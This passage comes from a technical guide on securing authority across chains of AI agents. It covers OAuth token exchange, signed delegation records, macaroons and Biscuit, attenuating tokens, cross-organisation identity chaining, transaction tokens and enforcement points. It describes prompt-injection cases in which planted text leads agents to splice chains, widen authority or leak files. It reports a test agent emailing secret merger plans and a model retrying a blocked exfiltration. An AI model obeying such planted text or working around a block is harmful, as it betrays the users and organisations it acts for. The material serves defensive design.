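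The server's signature prevents agents from inventing or altering records. The assistant's signature prevents a compromised server from inventing a handover by the assistant, and prevents the assistant from denying one it made. The assistant can still splice, because it can use its own key to sign a record that names the payments agent as the recipient, and the payments agent signs nothing. To make splicing harder, the invoice store must also verify that whoever presents the token is the recipient in the newest record. The assistant would then have to authenticate as the payments agent to use the spliced token, and a copied token might not be enough for that.

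*Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording a chain from narrowing it. The draft by Liu and colleagues allows the scope to shrink or stay the same at each hop, but never to grow. The authorization server must refuse a wider scope, and the resource server must also check that no hop widened it. But the scope field is optional, and without it the resource server sees only the final scope and has to trust the authorization server about the earlier hops. The draft also lets the resource server rely on the authorization server when detailed policies are too complex to compare automatically. A company that wants the resource server to verify the narrowing should therefore require the scope field in every record.

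The draft's continuity rule contains an error. Records are listed from newest to oldest. In the draft's two-hop example, agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, so the B-to-C record comes first and the A-to-B record second. The rule requires the delegator in each record after the first to match the recipient in the record before it, which compares A with C and rejects the example. It should compare the recipient in each record with the delegator in the record before it, which are both B in the example. A developer who follows the text literally would reject nearly every honest chain with more than one record.

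Each record adds about 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token. Five hops, the recommended maximum, can add 5 kilobytes, and many web servers accept only 8 kilobytes of headers. The draft allows the token to carry a reference to the chain instead, but this requires another call to the server.

### Signatures from the agents that act

If the agent that appears as the current actor has to sign for its own part, a copied token is no longer enough for a splice. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, offer this as one of two levels of evidence. In "declared" profiles, the authorization server vouches for the chain. In "verified" profiles, each actor also signs a proof of its step, and the token carries a running cryptographic commitment to the steps so far. With three levels of disclosure, this gives six profiles:

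| What the receiving service sees | Server vouches | Actors also sign | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every actor | declared-full | verified-full | Emergency change to critical infrastructure |
| A selection that the server makes, or none | declared-subset | verified-subset | Review of a company merger |
| Only the current actor | declared-actor-only | verified-actor-only | Processing of bank transfers |

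Each task gets an identifier at the start, which stays the same through every exchange. An agent enters the chain when it acts toward the next hop, not when it merely receives a token. A recipient can optionally sign a separate acknowledgment that it accepts responsibility for a particular hop.

The subset and actor-only profiles partly answer Lombardo's concern about disclosure, but a service cannot apply a rule about earlier actors that the profile hides from it. If the invoice store must reject anything that has passed through a compromised assistant, it needs a profile that reveals the assistant.

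In the declared profiles, only the server attests to the chain, so these profiles help against splicing only if the server makes the checks Chhaya asks for. In the verified profiles, the assistant would need the payments agent's signing key or cooperation to splice a chain.

McGuinness has written two companion drafts that differ in which party signs for each hop. In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), the server that adds an actor signs a receipt for that hop, so a deceived server would sign a valid receipt for a spliced hop. In a July 2026 draft on actor proofs, each actor signs its own participation and the target it authorized, and every proof is linked to the one before. The proofs are better at preventing splices, but they require every agent to have a key that it can keep safe.

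*AGENTCAP* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, requires a signature and a policy rule for each hop. The delegating agent signs the hop, and the rule must explicitly allow its type of agent to delegate to the recipient's type. If no rule lets assistants delegate to payments agents, the assistant's signature does not make the spliced hop valid. At each verification, the system checks the whole chain from the last hop back to the root instead of relying on an earlier result.

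None of the OAuth drafts is a standard, so developers should treat them as designs to learn from. Liu and colleagues' draft has had only one version, which expires on December 8, 2026. The second version of Prasad and colleagues' draft, from June 15, expires on December 17. McGuinness's actor profile has expired without a newer version, and the receipts draft was due to expire on October 29.

A company with a single authorization server can prevent most splices without any of these drafts. It can require each agent to make its own token exchange, address each token to one agent, and have the server decide which handovers to allow for each kind of task. Signed records are worth the extra keys and larger tokens when a chain crosses several authorization servers, or when auditors need evidence that does not depend on trusting one server.

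### If an authorized agent is compromised

Every remedy assumes that some of the agents are honest. An attacker who controls an agent with a legitimate place in the chain can still do the following:

| Remedy | What the compromised agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Enforced "may_act" | Exchange any token that lists it as a permitted actor |
| Audience match | Exchange tokens addressed to it, and ask for new ones addressed to an accomplice |
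| Server-side ledger | Misuse any handover that the ledger correctly records |
| Signature from the delegating agent | Sign a handover to any agent that the server accepts |
| Signature from the acting agent | Sign its own step, then misuse the authority that comes with it |

An attacker who controls the invoice agent instead of the assistant may not need a splice. Ana did ask the assistant for a total, and the assistant did hand the job to the invoice agent. The agent's credential matches the token's audience, the ledger contains the handover, and every signature is valid. The agent can still report a false total, or mark a genuine invoice as a duplicate so that nobody pays it. Prasad and colleagues exclude the safety of a request's content from their draft because a correct record of who passed on a request does not make the request safe.

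## Narrowing a token without asking the server

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every hop, because an agent cannot edit a token that the server has signed. Some other kinds of token let the holder add restrictions without contacting any server. The next recipient can add more restrictions but cannot remove the earlier ones.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known design. A macaroon is a bearer token, like the cookies that keep people logged in to websites, but it carries a list of restrictions called caveats. The paper compares three ways for a service in the middle to give a client limited access: making the client's requests itself, asking the target service for a narrower credential, or deriving one from the credential it already holds. Token exchange resembles asking the target service, except that the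 request goes to an authorization server. Macaroons let the holder derive the narrower credential.

They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recalculate the code, but nobody can recover the key from the code.

Suppose the chain again includes the reader agent, and the invoice store issues a macaroon that lets Ana's assistant read invoices and mark duplicates. The store has a secret key K, and the macaroon starts with a random identifier, id.

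1. The store calculates s0 = HMAC(K, id) and gives the assistant id and s0.
2. The assistant adds "supplier = 417". It uses s0 as the key and calculates s1 = HMAC(s0, "supplier = 417"). It gives the invoice agent id, the restriction and s1, but not s0.
3. The invoice agent adds "operation = read" and calculates s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read"). It gives the reader agent id, both restrictions and s2, but not s1.
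4. The reader agent sends all of this to the store with its request. The store starts from K, recalculates s0, s1 and s2, and compares the last value with the one it received. It then checks that the request is a read and concerns supplier 417.

Suppose planted text leads the reader agent to delete "operation = read" so that it can mark an invoice. The shorter list needs the signature s1, and the reader agent has only s2. If it sends s2, the store calculates s1, finds that the signatures differ and refuses the request. The reader agent cannot calculate s1 without s0 or K. Adding "operation = write" doesn't help either, because every restriction on the list must hold and no request is both a read and a write.

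But the invoice agent still has s1, so it can still mark duplicates. Like token exchange, narrowing limits the next agent, not the one that narrowed the token.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. The assistant could add one that makes the store refuse any request without recent confirmation that Ana's task is still active. Birgisson and colleagues consider these "third-party caveats" their main innovation. But Surapani and colleagues point out that a restriction only works if the service checking it can interpret it. For example, a store can't enforce "supplier = 417" if its software has no rule for suppliers.

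### Biscuit and public keys

The invoice store can check its own macaroons because it made K. If the company wants one token to work at the store, the payments service and the mail service, all three need K. The weakness of macaroons, according to *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, is that every service that can check one can also create one. An attacker who broke into the mail service could issue a macaroon for payments.

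Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the token with a private key that it never shares. Services check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures, so an attacker who breaks into the mail service cannot issue tokens.

The holder must still be able to add restrictions without the issuer's private key, so each part of a Biscuit token includes a public key for verifying the next part. The holder receives the token along with the private key that matches the last of these public keys. To add a restriction, the holder signs it and a new public key with that private key, then passes on only the new private key. The recipient can't remove the last restriction, much as with a macaroon, because they never received the private key that belongs to the shorter token.

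Biscuit's rules are written in a variant of Datalog, a logic language, so every service that checks a token needs software to evaluate them.

### The draft on attenuating agent tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents and OAuth. It is an individual draft, not a standard. The first version appeared in March 2026, and the June 15 revision is due to expire on December 17.

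Suppose Ana handles suppliers 417 and 522. The authorization server issues a root token that lets the assistant read invoices and mark duplicates for either supplier. The assistant then creates and signs a narrower token for the invoice agent, without contacting the server:

| Field | Value in the invoice agent's token | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| jti | A new identifier | Appears only once in the chain |
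| iss | Fingerprint of the assistant's key | Matches the key in the parent token |
| iat, exp | 09:20, 09:22 | Issued no earlier than the parent, and expires no later |
| cnf | The invoice agent's public key | Present and valid |
| del_depth | 1 | One more than the parent's |
| del_max_depth | 1, so no further handover | No higher than the parent's |
| par_hash | Hash of the assistant's token | Matches the parent token exactly |
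| authorization_details | Read invoices, supplier 417 only | No new tools, and limits at least as strict |

The invoice agent sends the store both tokens with its request. An enforcement point at the store needs only the server's public key to start checking:

1. It rejects a chain that is too large or contains the same token twice.
2. It checks the root token's signature with the server's public key. The root must have depth 0 and no parent, and must not have expired.
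3. It takes the assistant's public key from the root token and uses it to check the signature on the invoice agent's token. It then applies the conditions in the table. In a longer chain, it repeats this step for each parent and child.
4. It checks that the last token permits the tool and the values in the request.
5. It checks a short proof that the invoice agent has signed with its own key. The proof covers the tool, the values, the last token's identifier and the time.

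The store refuses a request if any check fails. For example, it would refuse a request for supplier 522, a request to mark a duplicate, or a token to which the invoice agent had added payments. It must also refuse any token containing a kind of limit it does not recognize, because ignoring the limit would widen the token.

Under the draft, a tool with any limits accepts only the arguments those limits name. If the assistant's token limits only the supplier, it already forbids any request that includes a date, so the invoice agent's token cannot add a separate limit on the date. To allow such limits later, the server has to list every argument at the start and mark the unrestricted ones as "wildcard".

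The June version also permits fewer kinds of limit. In the March version, a limit could be a text pattern or a logical expression, which made it hard to tell whether a child was narrower than its parent. Niyikiza gives the example of a parent with the rule "amount < 10000" and a child with "(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000". The child's rule starts with the parent's but permits amounts a hundred times larger, because "and" takes precedence over "or". The March version relied on strict rules about parentheses to prevent this. The June version leaves such expressions to extensions, which must define a reliable way to compare them.

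The hash of the parent prevents one kind of splice, in which someone presents a token made for Ana's task under Ben's root. This might otherwise work if the assistant held similar root tokens for both tasks. The draft does not restrict which agents can receive a token. A compromised assistant could make one for the payments agent, but the assistant could not use it without that agent's private key.

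Neil Madden raised a further objection on the OAuth mailing list. A macaroon's recipient never gets the earlier signature, but here the invoice agent receives the assistant's broader token as part of the chain, so Madden asked what prevents the agent from using it. Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that the invoice agent would need the assistant's private key to sign the proof. This is a good answer as long as agents do not share keys. Anyone who steals the assistant's key can use all the authority in its token until the token expires.

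Niyikiza warns that a compromised agent can narrow a token in a way that serves an attacker. For example, a compromised assistant could restrict the invoice agent to supplier 522. The chain would still be valid, but Ana would get the wrong total.

### AGENTCAP

*AGENTCAP* combines signatures from the agents with a central policy. A policy engine issues each token for one action on one resource, within one session, and limits its lifetime and number of calls. The agent can then delegate the token to another agent in the same session. At each hop, the action and resource stay the same, the lifetime and number of calls cannot increase, and the number of further delegations allowed must decrease. An assistant therefore cannot turn a "write" token into a "read" token, and must hold a separate "read" token to delegate read access.

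The policy sets which types of agent may delegate to which, and the maximum depth of delegation. For Ana's assistant and invoice agent, a depth of one would be enough. Before every call, a gateway checks every hop in the chain for revocation, so revoking the assistant's token also stops the invoice agent.

The system can revoke tokens automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score after each refused request or other anomaly. Under the default settings, it loses write access after two anomalies in a row and all access after three. This restricts an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but an attacker could also plant text that provokes three refusals and shuts an agent down.

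The main tests used two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo supplied 949 attacks and InjecAgent 1,054. The researchers ran each model with and without AGENTCAP:

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AGENTCAP | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
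| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

Without attacks, AGENTCAP reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defense. The figures are therefore good evidence of how a carefully written policy performs on known tasks, but weaker evidence of how it would perform at a company whose users make requests nobody foresaw.

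They are also weak evidence about delegation, because the attacks target a single agent. Much of the protection may come from another check, which rejects a sensitive value, such as a payment's recipient, if it appears only in untrusted text. The evidence on delegation comes from a suite of software tests and a set of small scenarios, in which AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Processing a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, which is too short to include a call across a network.

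### Choosing between the holder and the server

The table compares token exchange with macaroons and Niyikiza's draft:

| | Token exchange | Macaroons | Niyikiza's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server call at each hop | Yes | No | No, once the root token exists |
| Narrowing while offline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Central policy | Server can decide on every handover | Only through the service's checks and third-party caveats | Only through the root token's limits |
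| Revocation | Server can refuse further exchanges, but issued tokens may last until they expire | Short lifetimes, or a caveat that requires fresh proof | Short lifetimes; the draft defines no revocation |
| Tied to a holder | Optional | Not by default | Always |
| What the service can log | User and agents, if the exchange records actors | Restrictions, but not who added them | Key of each holder, but not the user by default |
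| Product support | Keycloak, authentik and others; Microsoft has its own flow | Software libraries, but no standard | Reference implementation from Niyikiza's company, Tenuo |

Token exchange is the better choice for a chain like Ana's, which stays inside one company and can reach the server. The two extra calls probably matter little when each agent also waits for a language model, and they let the server check Ana's current rights, apply each agent's ceiling and refuse an unsuitable handover. Tokens that agents narrow themselves enforce only the limit from the previous hop, unless the root token or the receiving service supplies the other limits.

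The server also records every exchange. When agents narrow tokens themselves, a handover may leave no central record until someone presents the token. Under Niyikiza's draft, the company would need a register that matches keys to agents and a separate record that the task was Ana's.

Letting the holder narrow a token suits agents that make many short handovers, lose their connection, or must keep working when the server is down. However, the signed proof in Niyikiza's draft remains usable for about a minute, which is harmless if a read is repeated but not if a payment is. The draft therefore requires services to record the proofs they accept for payments and other actions with side effects. Services that accept the same proof must share that record, which limits how far they can work offline. One token typically takes 1 to 4 kilobytes, so even a chain of two may not fit in a request's headers,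 and Niyikiza advises sending chains in the body.

A company could combine the approaches by having the server check Ana's rights and issue a short-lived root token for each task, which agents could then narrow themselves for routine reads. In the draft's example, the agent requests the root token in its own name, so the company would have to link the request to Ana.

Madden (2024) describes another combination, in which the OAuth access token is itself a macaroon. An agent can restrict the token's scope or audience, or give it an earlier expiry time, without calling the server. The receiving service then asks the server what the token permits, and the answer reflects those restrictions. This moves the call to the server from the handover to the final check, so the server can still refuse a revoked token. Madden's main reservation is that macaroons have no standard, and the slides describe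 the most common library as quirky and not widely liked.

Payments should go through the server even in a combined system. In Ana's company, the assistant could narrow its own token when it needs an invoice read, but would have to ask the server for a new token before any agent pays a supplier. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft for the server's side, builds on token exchange and adds keys for agents, user consent, and revocation that extends to later tokens.

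## Passing a request between organisations

Until now, one authorization server has been able to identify Ana and her agents and interpret every scope in her chain. Suppose the total for supplier 417 does not match a reminder from the supplier. To find out why, the invoice agent needs the supplier's own list of unpaid invoices. The supplier's billing agent can provide it but accepts only tokens from the supplier's authorization server.

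That server has no account called "ana" and no record of which agents may act for her. It can't rely on scope names either. At Ana's company, "read" covers invoices, while at the supplier it might also cover contracts and price agreements. If the server compared the names, it would accept the supplier's "read" even if that scope allowed more than the company's. It would also reject "list-unpaid", the scope the task needs, because Ana's token doesn't contain it.

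The billing agent could also be a confused deputy, since it can open every customer's account. Ana's company cannot inspect or configure it. Reid and colleagues call this federated governance, where the organisations agree on shared rules but none of them controls every agent.

Contracts make Ana's case easier than some. Olivier (2026), in *Multi-hop delegation for AI agents, and how the consent chain gets lost*, an article for the authorization vendor Cerbos, reports a conference talk by the identity specialist George Fletcher. Fletcher argued that businesses can handle delegation to each other with contracts and a way to see what happened, but considered consumer cases unsolved.

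### Identity chaining

OAuth identity chaining replaces one token exchange with two steps at two servers. The company's server vouches for the request in a signed grant, and the supplier's server turns the grant into a token of its own. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe the method for any two trust domains, meaning groups of systems that each have their own authorization server. In Ana's case it works like this:

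1. The invoice agent finds the supplier's authorization server, either from information that the supplier's service publishes or from a fixed list.
2. It sends its current token to the company's server in a token exchange request. The target is the supplier's authorization server, not the billing agent.
3. The company's server checks the request against its policy and returns a signed grant. In the specification's example, the grant lasts 60 seconds.
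4. The invoice agent presents the grant to the supplier's server and indicates which service or scope it wants.
5. The supplier's server checks the signature with the company's public key and confirms that the grant is addressed to it. It must refuse if it cannot work out who the subject is. If its own policy allows the request, it issues an access token.
6. The invoice agent calls the billing agent with that token.

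If the billing agent then needs a service at a third organization, the same steps start again from the supplier's server.

The supplier has to trust the key of Ana's company in advance, but it should let grants signed with that key give access only to that company's customer account. Otherwise the company's server, or someone who had broken into it, could name another customer's employee in a grant and gain access to that customer's account.

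Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend addressing each grant to a single server. If the invoice agent sent the supplier's server a grant that also listed a bank's server, the supplier's server could present that grant to the bank.

The grant is a bearer token, so anyone who stole it could use it. To reduce this risk, the supplier's server can refuse any grant that has already been used and require the invoice agent to prove its identity. The company's server can also check that the agent is entitled to use the token it submits in step 2, which makes it harder to use a token stolen inside the company to gain access at the supplier.

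The supplier's server should not issue a refresh token, because the agent could use it to keep getting access after Ana had logged out or the company had revoked her access. Brian Campbell (2026), one of the specification's authors, wrote on the OAuth mailing list that he would prefer a ban. The older standards the method builds on only discourage refresh tokens, because a ban had met resistance.

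In a variant, the company's server makes both requests itself and gives the agent only the access token. The agent never holds a grant, and the supplier has to recognize only the company's server instead of every agent at the company. The server can also verify the agent's key and include it in the grant, so the supplier can issue a sender-constrained token. This arrangement is probably easier to control for a company with many agents.

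### What claims transcription can lose or widen

One server may not be able to interpret the other's claims, so either server can add, change or remove claims, a process Schwenkschuster and colleagues call claims transcription. Their example is a user who is "johndoe@a.example" in one domain and "doe.john@b.example" in the other. A server may also remove claims to protect privacy. For example, a bank might tell a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit but not that the customer has a premium account.

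In Ana's case, a careless transcription could look like this, with every signature valid:

| | Company's grant | Supplier's token | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | ana | customer-88 | The supplier's log identifies the company but not Ana |
| Scope | read | account-read | Access may now include contracts and prices |
| Further limit | Unpaid invoices only | None | The restriction is lost |
| Actors | invoice-agent, before it assistant | None | The supplier cannot refuse a particular agent |
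| Expiry | 09:23 | 10:22 | Access continues after the task has ended |

Schwenkschuster and colleagues require servers to verify that the requested scopes carry no more privilege than those in the original token. The company's server can check this for its own scope names, since "read" is narrower than "read write". But only the supplier knows what "account-read" covers, and only the company knows what Ana approved, so neither server alone can check that "account-read" stays within her approval.

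The specification sets no format for transcribed claims, only an expectation that both sides agree on their meaning and apply consistent access controls. An earlier version also included a sentence advising servers to put claims in separate namespaces or validate them, to prevent the "injection of invalid claims". When a reviewer asked what this meant, Campbell replied that he did not know, and the authors removed the sentence. The danger it seems to address is real, because a supplier's server that copies claims from a grant into its own token gives them the authority of its signature.

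The two organisations therefore need a written mapping between their scopes. It could state that the company's "read", limited to unpaid invoices, becomes the supplier's "list-unpaid" for customer 88 and nothing else, and that the supplier's server rejects any scope the mapping omits. Structured permissions of the kind Lodderstedt and colleagues define can include the customer number and the word "unpaid", if both servers support that permission type. Ena Infrastructure's *Ena OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange Profile for Chaining Identity and Authorization*, a set of rules for one group of deployments, covers scope mapping and the transcription of user identities separately.

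Liu and colleagues propose using their signed delegation records as a common format for transcription. The supplier's server could then check which agent passed on the request, and under what limits, before issuing a token. This would preserve the actors and the restriction in Ana's example, but it would not settle the scope. A record that the company narrowed "read write" to "read" does not define what either name means at the supplier.

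The company may deliberately hide the names of its agents so that the supplier learns less about how it works, but the supplier then can't block an agent that it knows an attacker has taken over. A reference number for the task, which the company can look up in its own logs, would at least let the two investigate together.

### The identity assertion grant

Companies often let employees sign in to many applications with one account, through a server called an identity provider. The identity provider controls who can open each application, but not how the applications then interact. If Ana connects an assistant to an outside chat service, she approves the connection at the chat service, and her company's identity provider is not involved.

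Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, put the identity provider in the middle. Their design, also known as Cross-App Access, is a stricter version of identity chaining. It works only if both the application and the outside service already rely on the same identity provider for sign-in. Suppose the supplier lets Ana's colleagues sign in to its customer portal with their company accounts:

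1. Ana signs in to the assistant through the company's identity provider, and the assistant receives signed proof of her identity.
2. The assistant sends this proof to the identity provider and asks for a grant for the supplier's authorization server.
3. The identity provider applies the company's policy. If it agrees, it issues a grant that identifies Ana, the supplier's server and the application that may use the grant.
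4. The assistant exchanges the grant at the supplier's server for an access token to the portal.

The company can now decide centrally which applications may connect to the portal, for which employees and with which scopes. It can stop issuing grants for an application everywhere at once, and it has a record of each grant. Without this central control, administrators struggle to track connections that employees approve one by one, according to *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (2026) from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the Model Context Protocol.

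The supplier's server can still reject the grant or allow less than it requests. The company therefore controls whether a connection starts, but not what the supplier's token permits or how long it lasts. Ana also loses the chance to decide for herself, because the supplier does not need to ask for her consent again. This is reasonable for company data, as long as the company's policy allows less access than Ana would have clicked through on a consent screen.

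For a chain of agents, the design has two weaknesses. First, proof of sign-in establishes who Ana is, not what she asked for, so the identity provider has no earlier scope to compare the request with and has to set the limit through its own policy. Second, Parecki and colleagues leave open how the identity provider should process an actor token and whether the grant should identify an agent. A grant may therefore identify Ana and the application but not the agent that is acting.

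The invoice agent has a further problem because the assistant gave it an access token, not proof of Ana's sign-in. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived credential for such cases. It carries evidence of the delegation chain, so a server can issue an onward grant without making the user sign in again.

Some jobs have no user, such as a nightly comparison of the two companies' records. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), an individual draft whose authors include engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, lets the platform that runs an agent vouch for the agent. Once the outside server is set up to trust the platform, administrators do not have to register each new agent. The draft does not cover agents acting for a user.

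### Transaction tokens inside one organization

Once the invoice agent's request reaches the supplier, it may pass through several internal services. Forwarding the access token or giving each service its own credential has the same drawbacks here as between agents. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a third option, a signed token that carries the user's identity and the purpose of one request unchanged through a single trust domain.

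1. The invoice agent calls the supplier's public endpoint with its access token.
2. The endpoint sends that token to the supplier's transaction token service, along with the scope it needs and any details to protect, such as "customer 88".
3. The service issues a transaction token, which normally lasts a few minutes at most.
4. The endpoint passes the transaction token to the billing agent, which sends the same token to the ledger. The ledger can send it on to the document store.

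Suppose planted text leads the billing agent to request customer 91's invoices. The agent cannot change the customer number in the token without invalidating the signature, so the ledger can compare the request with the token and refuse. Hardy's operating system had no such record to compare with the compiler's request. This protection works only if the endpoint included the customer number in the token and the ledger checks it.

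The supplier uses an access token to decide whether to admit a request, then a transaction token to preserve the facts of that request within its own systems. Tulshibagwale and colleagues specify that a transaction token is neither an access token nor proof of the sender's identity, so the ledger needs another way to confirm that the caller is the billing agent.

They also do not narrow authority at each hop. In the basic flow, every service receives the same token, so the document store gets the same context as the billing agent. The original request should therefore have as narrow a purpose as possible, and each service needs its own rules for what each caller may do. The token can also outlast the access token used to obtain it, if the token service's policy allows.

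An internal service can start a transaction without an outside request, for example on a schedule, and may ask to act as a particular user. This is useful for overnight jobs, but the service could be confused into choosing the wrong user. The supplier should restrict which services may make such requests, and for which users.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds an "actor" field for the agent performing the action and a "principal" field for the person or system that set the agent to work.

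A transaction token should not leave the organisation because it can reveal internal details. If Ana's company used transaction tokens, the invoice agent would need to convert one before contacting the supplier. *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) combines the two methods. The agent submits the transaction token to its own authorization server, which removes whatever the partner does not need and issues a grant for the partner's server (DeCock, 2026, *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*).

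### What Agent2Agent leaves to the deployer

The invoice agent and the billing agent also need a common way to exchange messages. Agent2Agent, the protocol that Unit 42 used in its session smuggling tests, lets an agent publish a card describing itself so other agents can find it and send it tasks. But according to Olivier, the messages do not directly carry the identity of the user or the client. The agents establish identity at the transport layer, the connection that carries the messages.

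The billing agent can therefore confirm which agent has connected. If the message asks for unpaid invoices "on behalf of Ana", those words are ordinary text that any agent could write. To give the supplier real evidence, the deployer has to:

- obtain a token that represents Ana's request, for example through identity chaining
- send it with the connection's credentials, not in the text that the model reads
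- have software outside the billing agent's model check it before the task starts
- get a new, suitably narrow token if the billing agent passes the task on

Giving the invoice agent a permanent credential for the supplier is easier, and the protocol would work just as well. But every clerk's request would then have the same authority, so a clerk who isn't allowed to see a supplier's account could get access by asking the agent.

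Olivier notes that the Model Context Protocol secures the single hop from a client to a tool server but does not define how to carry a user's authority across several hops. In September 2026 Google moved Agent2Agent into the Agentic AI Foundation, so one body now hosts both protocols. Trent points out in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (2026) that the move does not settle whose token the final system receives.

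### Which specifications are ready

The OAuth specifications are at different stages of standardisation. The IETF has approved identity chaining, and its OAuth working group has adopted the identity assertion grant and transaction tokens as drafts. Individual drafts have no formal standing in the IETF.

| Specification | Authors | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining | Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved as a future Proposed Standard; awaiting editing for publication in August 2026 |
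| Identity assertion grant | Parecki and colleagues | Working-group draft; the May 2026 version was due to expire on November 22 |
| Transaction tokens | Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working-group draft with consensus; planned submission for approval in December 2026 |
| Transaction token chaining | Fletcher | Individual draft; expires January 7, 2027 |
| Identity continuation assertion | McGuinness | Individual draft; expires December 9, 2026 |
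| Transaction tokens for agents | Raut | Individual draft; the April 2026 version was due to expire on October 6 |

DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the OAuth working group, so many of them will probably never become standards. Identity chaining is the safest to build on, because its text is nearly final and it combines two published standards. DeCock notes that developers can already implement it through extension points in Duende IdentityServer, his employer's product. The identity assertion grant is also usable where both sides support the same version, and Keycloak has added support for it. With either one, Ana's company and the supplier still have to agree on what each scope means.

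## Checking and revoking authority at the receiving service

Narrow grants and tokens help only if an enforcement point refuses requests that exceed them. An enforcement point is ordinary software outside the language model that allows or refuses each action.

The model cannot check authority itself, because planted text that leads an agent to make a payment can also lead it to treat the payment as allowed. Dantuluri and Sundi write, "If the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent could read classified files and send email, and the only safeguard was a prompt telling it not to leak anything. The planted text presented the leak as part of a compulsory compliance audit, and in all five trials the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker.

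Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacks on each of two small open models. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of them and the other in 44, and the enforcement point refused every proposal. In a longer test, one of the models was told that the system had blocked it from sending data to an outside address, and it tried again on its next turn. Stronger models probably resist more often, but protection based on that resistance would still depend on how they respond to each attack. Guardrails try to stop a model from obeying planted text, and *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that their success varied with the model, the type of attack and the attacker's persistence. An enforcement point limits what the agent can do even when the model obeys the planted text.

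### Where to put the enforcement point

| Place | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agents and all their tools | One policy and one log; also covers outside services that the company cannot change | Agents can avoid it if they have another route to a service |
| Tool server | Has the exact tool and values in each call | Every server needs its own checks, and an agent that reaches the data directly avoids them |
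| Resource server | Guards the data or action itself, and has current facts such as who owns an invoice | The company cannot change one that belongs to someone else |

The Agentic AI Foundation assigns the authorization server to establish who is asking and what they have been granted. The tool server then checks that the token is valid for that server and that local policy allows the call.

Ana's company should put the full set of checks in its own invoice store and payments service, and use a gateway for services it does not control. The gateway needs network rules that stop agents from connecting to those services directly. Tran-Truong and colleagues would also route messages between agents, writes to shared memory and requests to delegate through the enforcement point, because each can move data or authority.

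The checks take little time. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 microseconds per decision in their authorization broker, compared with about 190 milliseconds for the model that screens content in their company's product. Most of the delay would come from the network.

### The checks in order

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Signature and expiry | A forged, altered or outdated token |
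| 2. Audience | A genuine token meant for another service |
| 3. Sender's key | A stolen token |
| 4. Subject and current actor | A user without the necessary rights, or an agent that may not act for that user |
| 5. Scope | A kind of action the token does not permit |
| 6. Arguments of the call | A permitted kind of action with the wrong recipient, record or amount |
| 7. State of the grant | A task that someone has cancelled or that has already finished |

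The service checks the signature first because it cannot rely on anything else in the token until the signature is verified. After that, the order matters less for security, since one failure is enough to refuse the request. Checking the state of the grant last saves a lookup for requests that would fail anyway. Tran-Truong and colleagues also recommend recording the exact reason for each refusal, which makes mistakes in the policy easier to find.

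Two common methods tie a token to a key held by the sender. With mutual TLS, the agent presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection and proves that it holds the matching private key. The service checks the certificate against a fingerprint in the token. With DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), the agent signs a small proof for each request, covering the request's address, type and time. The service checks the proof against a key fingerprint in the token. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, describes both as ways to reduce the reuse of stolen tokens, although its minimal version uses bearer tokens for simplicity.

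This protection depends on keeping the key secure. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker withstood 11 kinds of attack and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, but it accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could also present the victim agent's identity. The check also doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still uses its own token and key.

A scope such as "pay" does not limit who receives the money. *CapLite* (2026), a defense for agents that run on small models, therefore uses ordinary code to check the arguments that carry authority, such as a recipient, before each action that changes something. Each of these arguments must exactly match a whole value that the code has taken from the user's request. The code also checks web addresses in tools that only read, because fetching an address the attacker chose is itself an action. It refuses tools it cannot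 classify, and the first refusal stops all remaining changes.

An audit of 25,452 test runs found no call that broke these rules. This is strong evidence that the code applied its rules consistently, but the audit did not measure whether the rules prevent every harmful action. The method also needs the right values in the request. If Ana asks an agent to pay this month's invoices, she will not type each supplier's account number, so the payments service must check each number against a trusted supplier register.

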